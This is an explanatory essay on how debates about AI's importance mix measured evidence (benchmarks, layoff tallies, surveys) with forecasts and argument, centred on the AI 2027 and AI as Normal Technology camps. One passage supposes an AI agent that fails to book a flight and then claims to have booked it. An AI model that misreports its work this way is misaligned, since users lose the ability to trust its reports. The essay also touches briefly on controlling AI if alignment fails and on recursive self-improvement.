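# Measured evidence and speculation in debates about the importance of AI

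## What is being claimed when someone says that AI matters?

Debates about the importance of artificial intelligence (AI) concern how much AI systems change the world today and how much later ones will change it. Computer scientists, economists, company executives and campaigners draw on both measurements, such as test scores, payroll records and company accounts, and reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet, which critics often call speculation. Defenders of this reasoning answer that AI changes too fast to wait until the effects show up in the statistics.

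Many of these arguments run on sentences that can carry several claims at once. Take "AI can do a software engineer's job". Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, chose this profession as their test case because AI's abilities are furthest along there and firms have adopted the tools exceptionally fast. Someone who utters the sentence may mean any of the following:

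1. A present system passes certain tests of programming.
2. Firms use AI for engineers' work, and gain from it.
3. Later systems will do the whole job by a stated year.
4. If they did, certain consequences would follow, for wages, say, or for the pace of AI research.
5. Those consequences would be good, or bad.

The statements about tests and about firms are claims about the present. They concern systems or effects that exist, so someone could check them today. The statements about a stated year and about what would follow are claims about the future. Speakers easily move between these claims, and evidence for one is then mistaken for evidence for the others.

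### Passing tests

Capability means what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for software engineering, consists of real problem reports from open-source projects. For each report, the system has to change the code so that it fixes the fault and passes the project's own tests. A laboratory can score a model within days of finishing it.

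A high score supports the claim that the system can solve problems like those in the set, but showing that it can do the job takes more evidence. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three opponents to list what they agree on. Those opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that even superhuman results on SWE-bench would not imply that a system could start replacing engineers, because they doubt the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The other three accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but the two sides disagree about its size.

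### Changing how firms work

Impact means what changes in the world because people use AI, such as output, jobs and harm. The evidence comes from firms' records, employment statistics and surveys, and it comes late because a firm has to adopt a tool and reorganise around it before there is much to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up execution, but deciding what to build and delivering a finished product are hard to automate, and they argue that better models alone will not change that. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* makes the more general argument that a system that crosses some threshold of capability will affect productivity only after industries have developed the complementary innovations needed to use it.

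Even a simple question about AI's impact, how many programmers have lost their jobs to it, has no official answer. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) points out that no US government agency counts such losses. The closest substitute is a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. Through October 2026, employers had cited AI for 121,401 announced cuts across all industries, about a fifth of the total. New York State's records show a much smaller share. The state's mass-layoff notice form has included a checkbox for AI since March 2025, and by late May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, one company had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000.

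Both figures rely on what employers report about themselves. Employers announcing cuts have a reason to name AI. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive it better than financial trouble. Companies may also have reasons to leave the box on the state form empty. Counting layoffs may also miss AI's effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research that finds the effect in slower hiring. That would fit a Stanford finding, reported by IBTimes Australia, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024, though the fall alone does not show that AI caused it.

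Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use. Beliefs about AI's future can therefore have an impact, but the anticipatory cuts reflect predictions and don't measure what AI does now.

### The whole job, by a stated year

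A forecast is a claim about the future with a date and a probability or range, precise enough for someone to score it later. The evidence that settles it becomes available on that date, or when the event happens, if that is sooner. Until then, the forecaster can only give reasons for believing the forecast.

Few public statements about programmers are that precise. Boris Cherny created Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes code, runs commands and opens files for users. Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026) reports that he told CNN software engineers' jobs would begin to disappear before the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, in Czech, gives a milder version, in which he predicted in March that the profession would begin to change markedly by the end of the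 year. In both accounts he adds that the job title may become something like "builder" and that the work will broaden. With a few weeks of 2026 left, CNN observed that the occupation still existed, though its tasks had changed. This supports his prediction if he meant that the work would change, but counts against it if he meant that jobs would disappear.

Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) reports a less specific claim by the chief executive of SAP, a large maker of business software. He thinks AI could replace all the company's human developers within a few years. The words "could" and "a few years" leave no date on which to check the claim.

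The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of computer programmers will fall 7% between 2025 and 2035, IBTimes Australia reports. The bureau uses "programmer" narrowly, for people who write code to a specification, and expects the broader group of software developers to keep growing. It gives no probability for the projection, but anyone can check it against the 2035 figures. The split also shows how much a claim about jobs depends on what counts as the job, since someone who predicts a decline could be right about programmers and wrong about developers.

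Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen forecast when a larger event will happen, the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI). Strong AGI is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well and more cheaply. In the 2025 essay, their median years were 2030, 2035 and 2033, meaning the years by which each forecaster thought strong AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. When they published *AI 2027* a few months earlier, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so readers can see that the estimates changed and ask why.

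Some forecasts extrapolate, meaning they continue a measured trend beyond the data. In a 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner used a chart by the evaluation group METR. It plots the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The horizon was then doubling about every seven months, and if that trend continued, systems would handle month-long tasks by 2030. Toner said other people object that the chart covers isolated software and reasoning problems, and that a 50% success rate is too low to be of much practical use. Both groups could be right, because the first is making a claim about future systems and the second about current ones.

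### What would follow, and whether it would be good

A person can accept or reject "if AI did the whole job, wages would fall" without any view on whether it will. In the 2025 essay, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it more likely than not within a decade. Yet all five agree that if companies developed and deployed it in that time, the result would be nothing like a normal technology. When earlier machines took over a task, workers moved to another, but strong AGI would by definition be better than they are at moving to the new task too.

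Nobody can observe such a consequence in advance, so people often support it with a mechanism argument, which derives a claim about the future from how a kind of system works, without relying on a trend. The classic example, which Toner retells, comes from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who worked with Alan Turing. Good argued that if a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task, it would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument includes no date, and someone who accepts every step may still doubt that the first such machine will ever exist.

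People can investigate the separate steps of this loop, and its possible limits, before any machine of Good's kind exists. Toner mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve algorithms. It shortened the training of one of Google's own models by about 1%, which is a small-scale case of AI improving AI. She also lists what might stop the loop from accelerating out of control: people still have to check the output for errors, the systems may lack research judgement, and some experiments have to take place in the physical world.

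Some reassuring predictions also rest on mechanism arguments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects coders to be busier and better paid than ever, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman*. He reasons that people who save time take on more work, and that cheaper software creates demand for more software. Infobae's article on Cherny gives an example of unmet demand. The director of nutrition at the Mid-Ohio Food Collective, a food charity, used Claude Code to make a game for choosing healthier food, which her team had had in mind since 2017. The example shows that unmet demand for software exists, but not that engineers will be the ones to meet it.

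Whether any of this would be good is a separate question. Cherny expects AI to be "disruptive" for engineers and hopes that it will be wonderful for humanity in the long run, and the two views are compatible. Researchers can measure who gains, who loses and by how much. But two people with the same data may still disagree about how to weigh an engineer's lost career against cheap software for a food charity, and waiting won't help them resolve it.

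### "Speculative" as a description and as a dismissal

People call nearly every claim about the future "speculative," so the word is close to useless unless someone narrows it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein proposed that a hypothesis is a speculation for a person who does not know that there is evidence for it. In *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book, Samuel Schindler objects that this definition confuses speculation with ignorance. Someone who does not know the evidence for man-made climate change, for example, is uninformed rather than speculating. Schindler also thinks Achinstein is plainly wrong to allow that Newton's law of gravitation counts as a speculation.

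His objection is a reason to look at what a claim's proponents have laid out rather than what any one speaker knows. A claim is then speculation when it comes with no stated reasoning from evidence to conclusion. "AI will soon do every engineer's job", with nothing after it, is speculation. An extrapolated forecast includes such reasoning, because it gives a trend and assumes that the trend continues. A mechanism argument includes it in its premises. The reasoning may be bad, but critics can say where it fails.

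As a description, "speculation" leaves open whether a claim is true. Scientists use the word this way for their own hypotheses, to tell readers how much weight to give them and to invite a test. As a dismissal, it means that the claim does not deserve attention. Schindler reports Achinstein's list of the attitudes scientists and philosophers have taken: that one should never speculate in science, that one may speculate only if one then tests the idea, and that one may speculate without limit. A critic who dismisses all talk of future AI as speculation has adopted the strictest of these attitudes, and so rejects forecasts that give a date, which can be checked, along with idle talk.

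### The proximate future

The suspicion has a precedent in ubiquitous computing, a research programme that began at Xerox PARC in California in the late 1980s. It aimed to put small, powerful computers into clothing, pockets, buildings and appliances. Dourish and Bell (2011) studied the stories that drove the programme in *Divining a Digital Future*. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, took from them the idea of the "proximate future", one that technologists always place just around the corner. She summarizes their argument as being that a focus on this future distracts people from the present and absolves technologists of responsibility for it.

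Burrell wrote days after AI executives and researchers had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She argued that such a future suits people with money in AI, because it creates urgency and is "ultimately unfalsifiable", and that it draws attention from racial bias in facial recognition, breaches of privacy and the exploitation of workers. But in the same essay she invites readers to check old predictions against the facts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that self-driving cars would imminently replace human drivers. If those predictions can fail, a claim about the future can be disproved, unless it has no deadline.

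Visions of this kind can partly come true. With ubiquitous computing, much of the capability arrived without the promised impact. Dourish and Bell call ubiquitous computing a myth, but say explicitly that they do not mean it was false or mistaken. Some form of it is now part of ordinary life for anyone with an internet-connected phone. Burrell owns a connected washing machine and a speaker that keeps her shopping list, but complains that the chores and the tedium are still there.

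Burrell's point about money applies more strongly to AI now than when she made it, because the same companies sell present products and announce future systems. Newspapers reported Cherny's prediction as Anthropic was about to list its shares, in an offering that would value it at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Báo Mới's *Chân dung vị kỹ sư đứng sau cú huých AI lớn nhất*. A venture investor told CNN that people considering the shares were asking how much more Claude Code could grow. In that setting, a forecast about engineers' jobs is partly a forecast of sales. But Altman also sells coding tools, and he predicts the opposite, so commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the evidence but does little to show which of the two men is right.

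The speed of change is also a problem for those who would rather discuss only present systems. Toner recalled that in 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* published a well-sourced report on OpenAI's difficulties in scaling up its models, and that on the same day OpenAI unveiled o3, which François Chollet, a noted sceptic, called a significant breakthrough on a benchmark he had created. Both accounts were partly true. A careful survey of what firms gain from AI can take a year to design, run and publish, and by then many of those firms will be using a different system.

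## Do people who discuss today's AI and people who discuss future AI talk past each other?

People talk past each other when each answers a claim the other has not made. For example, one says AI will transform the economy, the other replies that few firms profit from it yet, and both may be right. If most disputes about AI were like that, separating claims about today's AI from claims about future AI would end them. The best support for this hope comes from a dispute between two well-known camps, whose members wrote out their views at length and then met to compare them.

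### A search for disagreement that failed

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two weeks later, by coincidence, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. To everyone's surprise, they found none. Carlini, who brought the group together, drafted an essay for Asterisk listing eleven points of agreement, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

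Several of these describe the next few years. The group expects AI to behave much like earlier technologies until strong AGI exists. They think industries will hand work over to it gradually. When AI automates one part of AI research, they expect other parts to limit the pace, so research will speed up only moderately. But they still expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

The rest mostly concern policy. The whole group agrees that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. They would not give current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate the systems, and governments to build up technical expertise. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, but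 disagree about how likely it is.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say they agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. On other points, the group agrees only that something is possible, or that none of them would be very surprised by it. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% can both agree with such a statement.

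### The shared predictions in 2026

The group expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do so on every capability benchmark named in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. They thought this possible even for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely.

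Test scores have moved quickly in that direction. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported that the best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed. The same month, the research institute Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score on an earlier version of those problems was about 5% in July 2025.

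The weakest of the shared predictions may be that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently. FrontierMath scores are weak evidence on this, because the people who set the problems already know the answers. But in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the important results are correct and the model needed little human guidance, the group was too cautious by more than two years, at least about mathematics.

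Their prediction about everyday tasks is harder to score because no outcome could refute it. They wrote that none of them would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They had in mind a system that usually succeeds but sometimes gets lost in the website, fails to book the flight and then claims to have booked it. They all think an AI could score highly on benchmarks and still be unreliable at everyday tasks, which people who cite one against the other tend to forget.

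### Laboratory or world

The camps disagree about what happens once AI research is fully automated. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically then. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends partly on its environment, so developers would have to learn from its use in the world, which limits how fast they can go.

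Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside account of the normal-technology view, illustrates the difference with chess and driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because developers have to test each stage on real roads and learn from it before the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in many other kinds of work. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. People who expect faster change might answer that programming is more like chess than driving, and that a system with superhuman programming skills may learn other things easily.

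Second Thoughts reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge of AI and will not skimp on safety. The *AI 2027* scenario takes the opposite position on both, and people in it soon give AI systems more and more autonomy.

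Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether developers can reach strong AGI mostly inside a laboratory. Clarifying terms would not resolve this disagreement, which has large practical consequences. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the flaws that make today's AI fail at tasks such as booking a flight will disappear within about ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and think humans will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. All five want ways of controlling AI that work even if alignment fails, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect such controls to fail against increasingly superhuman systems. They therefore consider alignment extremely important, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as one helpful measure among several.

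Both camps expect much the same until AI can do most of the work of AI research, so their disagreement hardly shows in the short run. That is probably why the workshop found so little disagreement.

### The charge of distraction

An older, less friendly dispute is between two groups that Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists want it to go to the far more powerful systems that may come later. The presentists' main complaint, also made in Burrell's essay, is that concern about future AI is a distraction. Baum (2016) quoted an early version from Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) a distraction from AI's very real current problems.

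Critics made the charge again in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and others warned of the dangers of more advanced AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had warned of AI's present risks for many years and that science fiction should not be treated as science. That same year, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added two political objections. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

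Both objections concern the effects of talking about extinction, and neither gives a reason to think that the danger is small. *Nature*'s critics addressed the danger itself. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, accuses the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the danger is real and an influential journal helps to silence discussion of it, the harm could be enormous. The editorial's conclusion, quoted in another reply, *Big bang, low bar*, asks for serious discussion of "actual risks", but the two sides disagree about whether extinction is one of them.

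People talked past each other in this exchange. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk, which helps here. Someone can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and also that companies exploit this fear to shape regulation in their favour. It is also possible to think the risk is negligible and still object that *Nature* gave no argument for that view.

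### Two fields that seldom meet

The quarrel has an academic counterpart in the split between AI ethics, which studies issues such as bias, fairness and accountability in the systems people use, and AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems, including much more capable ones, reliable and under control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on these subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-author links connected people in the same category. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in a network of the same shape with the labels shuffled.

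Co-authorship measures who works together, and people who never work together may still read each other carefully. The two fields also overlap more than one would expect from the headline figure. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that the links between the fields run through a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the share was still 86.4% after shuffling the labels, so most of that concentration comes from the overall structure of the network.

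The papers' own statements about the other field are better evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers on how much they engage with the other field's positions and combine the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 discussed both sets of concerns but barely connected them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Attacks were rare on both sides but more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

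The scores are somewhat uncertain, because when the two researchers scored a sample, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. The "disengaged" category also includes many papers that had no reason to mention the other field, such as a technical study of how models cope with noisy data. Still, the figures suggest that most researchers in the two fields don't address each other, rather than talking past each other. When they do address each other, the subject is often whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the papers that try to connect the fields, and a similar share of the hostile ones, deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers.

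### Near and far in what respect?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. The research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could affect how later systems turn out, so people who worry about the long term have reason to care about current work. People who work on current problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

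Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the distinction itself. They found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the issue arises from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
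- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, a present system can have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could make inequality irreversible, and how today's demand for data might change what people regard as private. Researchers who sort every question into "near" or "far" are likely to miss such questions, because they involve both.

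The confusion can also misdirect an argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized the claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed it, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. It was about what would follow if such a machine were built. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already, a question the survey could not settle.

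They trace these disagreements to two sources. Some are empirical, such as how fast AI will progress, or whether anyone can do useful work on systems that do not exist yet. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others are moral, and rest on beliefs that no measurement of AI will change. A person who believes that the worst off should come first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever the forecasts say, and so may someone who feels a special obligation to people alive today.

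### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Researchers can test part of the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in three groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in a uniform style so that only the content would differ.

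Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction charge is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the main effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

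| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
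| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The only result that resembles distraction is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and was not reproduced in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

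*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the result as proof that the distraction claim is false, though it objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The post's title overstates the data by implying that one worry strengthens the other. Study 1 found such an effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing immediate harm, but in Study 3 the effect was smaller and no longer significant. Gilardi concludes more modestly, in a University of Zurich news item, that public debate need not be "either-or".

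The experiments also don't test most of the complaint, which Roytburg and Miller summarise as the claim that extreme but improbable risks take talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Members of the public can worry about both at once, but a grant committee with a fixed budget or a parliament with a full timetable has to choose, and testing the claim would require studying those decisions directly. A few minutes with five headlines also can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

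### A word with a future built in

Some misunderstandings probably begin with the word "AI". People use it for a program that sorts job applications, for a chatbot, and for a hypothetical machine that can do everything humans can. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, argue that the word also works like the political concepts described by the historian Reinhart Koselleck, which unite people behind an expected future. Such concepts raise expectations beyond what experience supports, and the people who use them help bring about what they claim to describe. In this view, someone who says "AI will change everything" is partly making a prediction and partly rallying people behind it.

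Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten feared catastrophe, five criticised both positions and three presented several views. The enthusiasts and the catastrophists both assumed that AI is accelerating towards a single outcome, which the enthusiasts called salvation and the catastrophists called damnation. Both groups concluded that someone had to act at once. The researchers object that this urgency favours whoever seems best placed to respond, often the technology companies, and leaves citizens little time to decide what they want.

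The sample is small, and they chose it for prominence, so it cannot show how most people use the word. Their technical case against fast timelines is also dated, since it rests partly on arithmetic mistakes made by GPT-4, a model from 2023. But the point about language still holds. When a company says "AI" will cure diseases and a critic replies that "AI" makes up legal citations, they are talking about different systems.

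### Where clearer wording does not help

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that such clarifications go far enough. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they describe their own position and that of *AI 2027* as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of reading evidence. The two worldviews differ on what causes what. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, after a long series of steps at which firms, institutions and governments can intervene. Faster progress in the laboratory leaves most of those steps in place. They warn that combining parts of both worldviews into a middle position may produce something inconsistent.

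Narayanan and Kapoor also report how their conversations with the *AI 2027* team fail. When the team asks what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then presses them for a picture of 2035 or 2045, and sees it as a weakness that they don't offer one. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the distant future depends so heavily on human choices that such scenarios mean little. Both sides understand the question but disagree about whether anyone can answer it.

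Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* co-author, wrote a long reply to the original essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that it mostly talks past them. One of their examples is a misunderstanding of their prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But by human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor meant the ability of people equipped with tools, including AI, so the limits of the unaided brain did not bear on their prediction. The factual question that remains is how much of the error in political forecasts comes from chance that no forecaster could remove.

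Their other example is harder to classify. Alexander considers AI research automation a crux, meaning that the answer to this question would change his mind on the larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them, because a system that improves its own design would still face external obstacles. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way. If so, the question matters to both camps, even if it matters more to one.

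The camps also disagree about the present. People who think AI is spreading at record speed point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access differs from use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 12% in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old by the standards of the field. The dispute is partly about words, because "adoption" can mean trying a tool, which happened fast, or changing how one works, which happened much more slowly. The camps still disagree about which of the two predicts AI's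 eventual impact, and better data would help answer that.

New supporters of the normal-technology essay also misread it, mistaking its claim about AI's impact for a claim about capability. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their case never depended on capabilities stalling. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it.

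People who disagree this deeply can still agree on what to do. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes that the near-term and long-term camps use what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they agree on a practical measure without reconciling their reasons for it. The policy half of the Asterisk list is an agreement of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor can support independent audits because auditing is how societies manage a powerful technology, and Kokotajlo can support them because he fears what an unaudited system might become. This approach works as long as neither camp has to give up much for the measure. It helps little with a measure such as halting the development of more capable systems, which makes sense only to someone who thinks those systems are close and dangerous.

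## What does it take to show what AI can do now, and how much it matters now?

Unlike a forecast, a claim about present AI can be checked today. But the result is narrow, such as a score on 500 programming problems or the number of minutes a developer spent on a task. Concluding from such a result that AI can do an engineer's work, or that AI matters, requires an inference that can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

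### Matching the test to the claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

Matching evidence to a claim is easy when the claim is about something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. If a model does well on standardised maths tests, people can reasonably use it as a calculator. It is harder when the claim is about something abstract, such as intelligence or reasoning, which researchers call a construct and can only test indirectly. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that solving Mathematical Olympiad problems does not by itself show that a model reasons about mathematics like an expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which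 go well beyond those problems.

A test can lack construct validity because it measures something else, such as language or test-taking skills, or measures the ability well at some levels and badly at others. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether the test covers all relevant cases, whether its scores agree with an already trusted standard, whether the results carry over to other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

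The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. The table lists three claims that people might base on a high score, with the brief's assessment of each.

| Claim | Does a high GPQA score support it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
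| AI can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| AI has general reasoning abilities | Largely not | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles |

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their scoring as subjective, and other experts might score the same evidence differently. They are also judging the evidence, so a verdict of "largely not" doesn't settle whether the model can reason. Adding results from quite different tests makes a better case for general reasoning than GPQA alone.

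Tests written for people can also mislead when they are given to AI. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that bar examiners can assume a candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Examiners can also assume that a person with one skill probably has similar ones, while AI's abilities are much more uneven. And a system may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell cites a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. A clinic that photographs lesions without rulers would have been unwise to rely on it.

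Mitchell concludes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world. Her examples don't fully support this, since several concern systems that are years old, but they do show that a high score needs an explanation before anyone generalises from it.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a narrow claim is unreliable if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is an edited version of the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. The model has no access to the tests that its fix has to pass.

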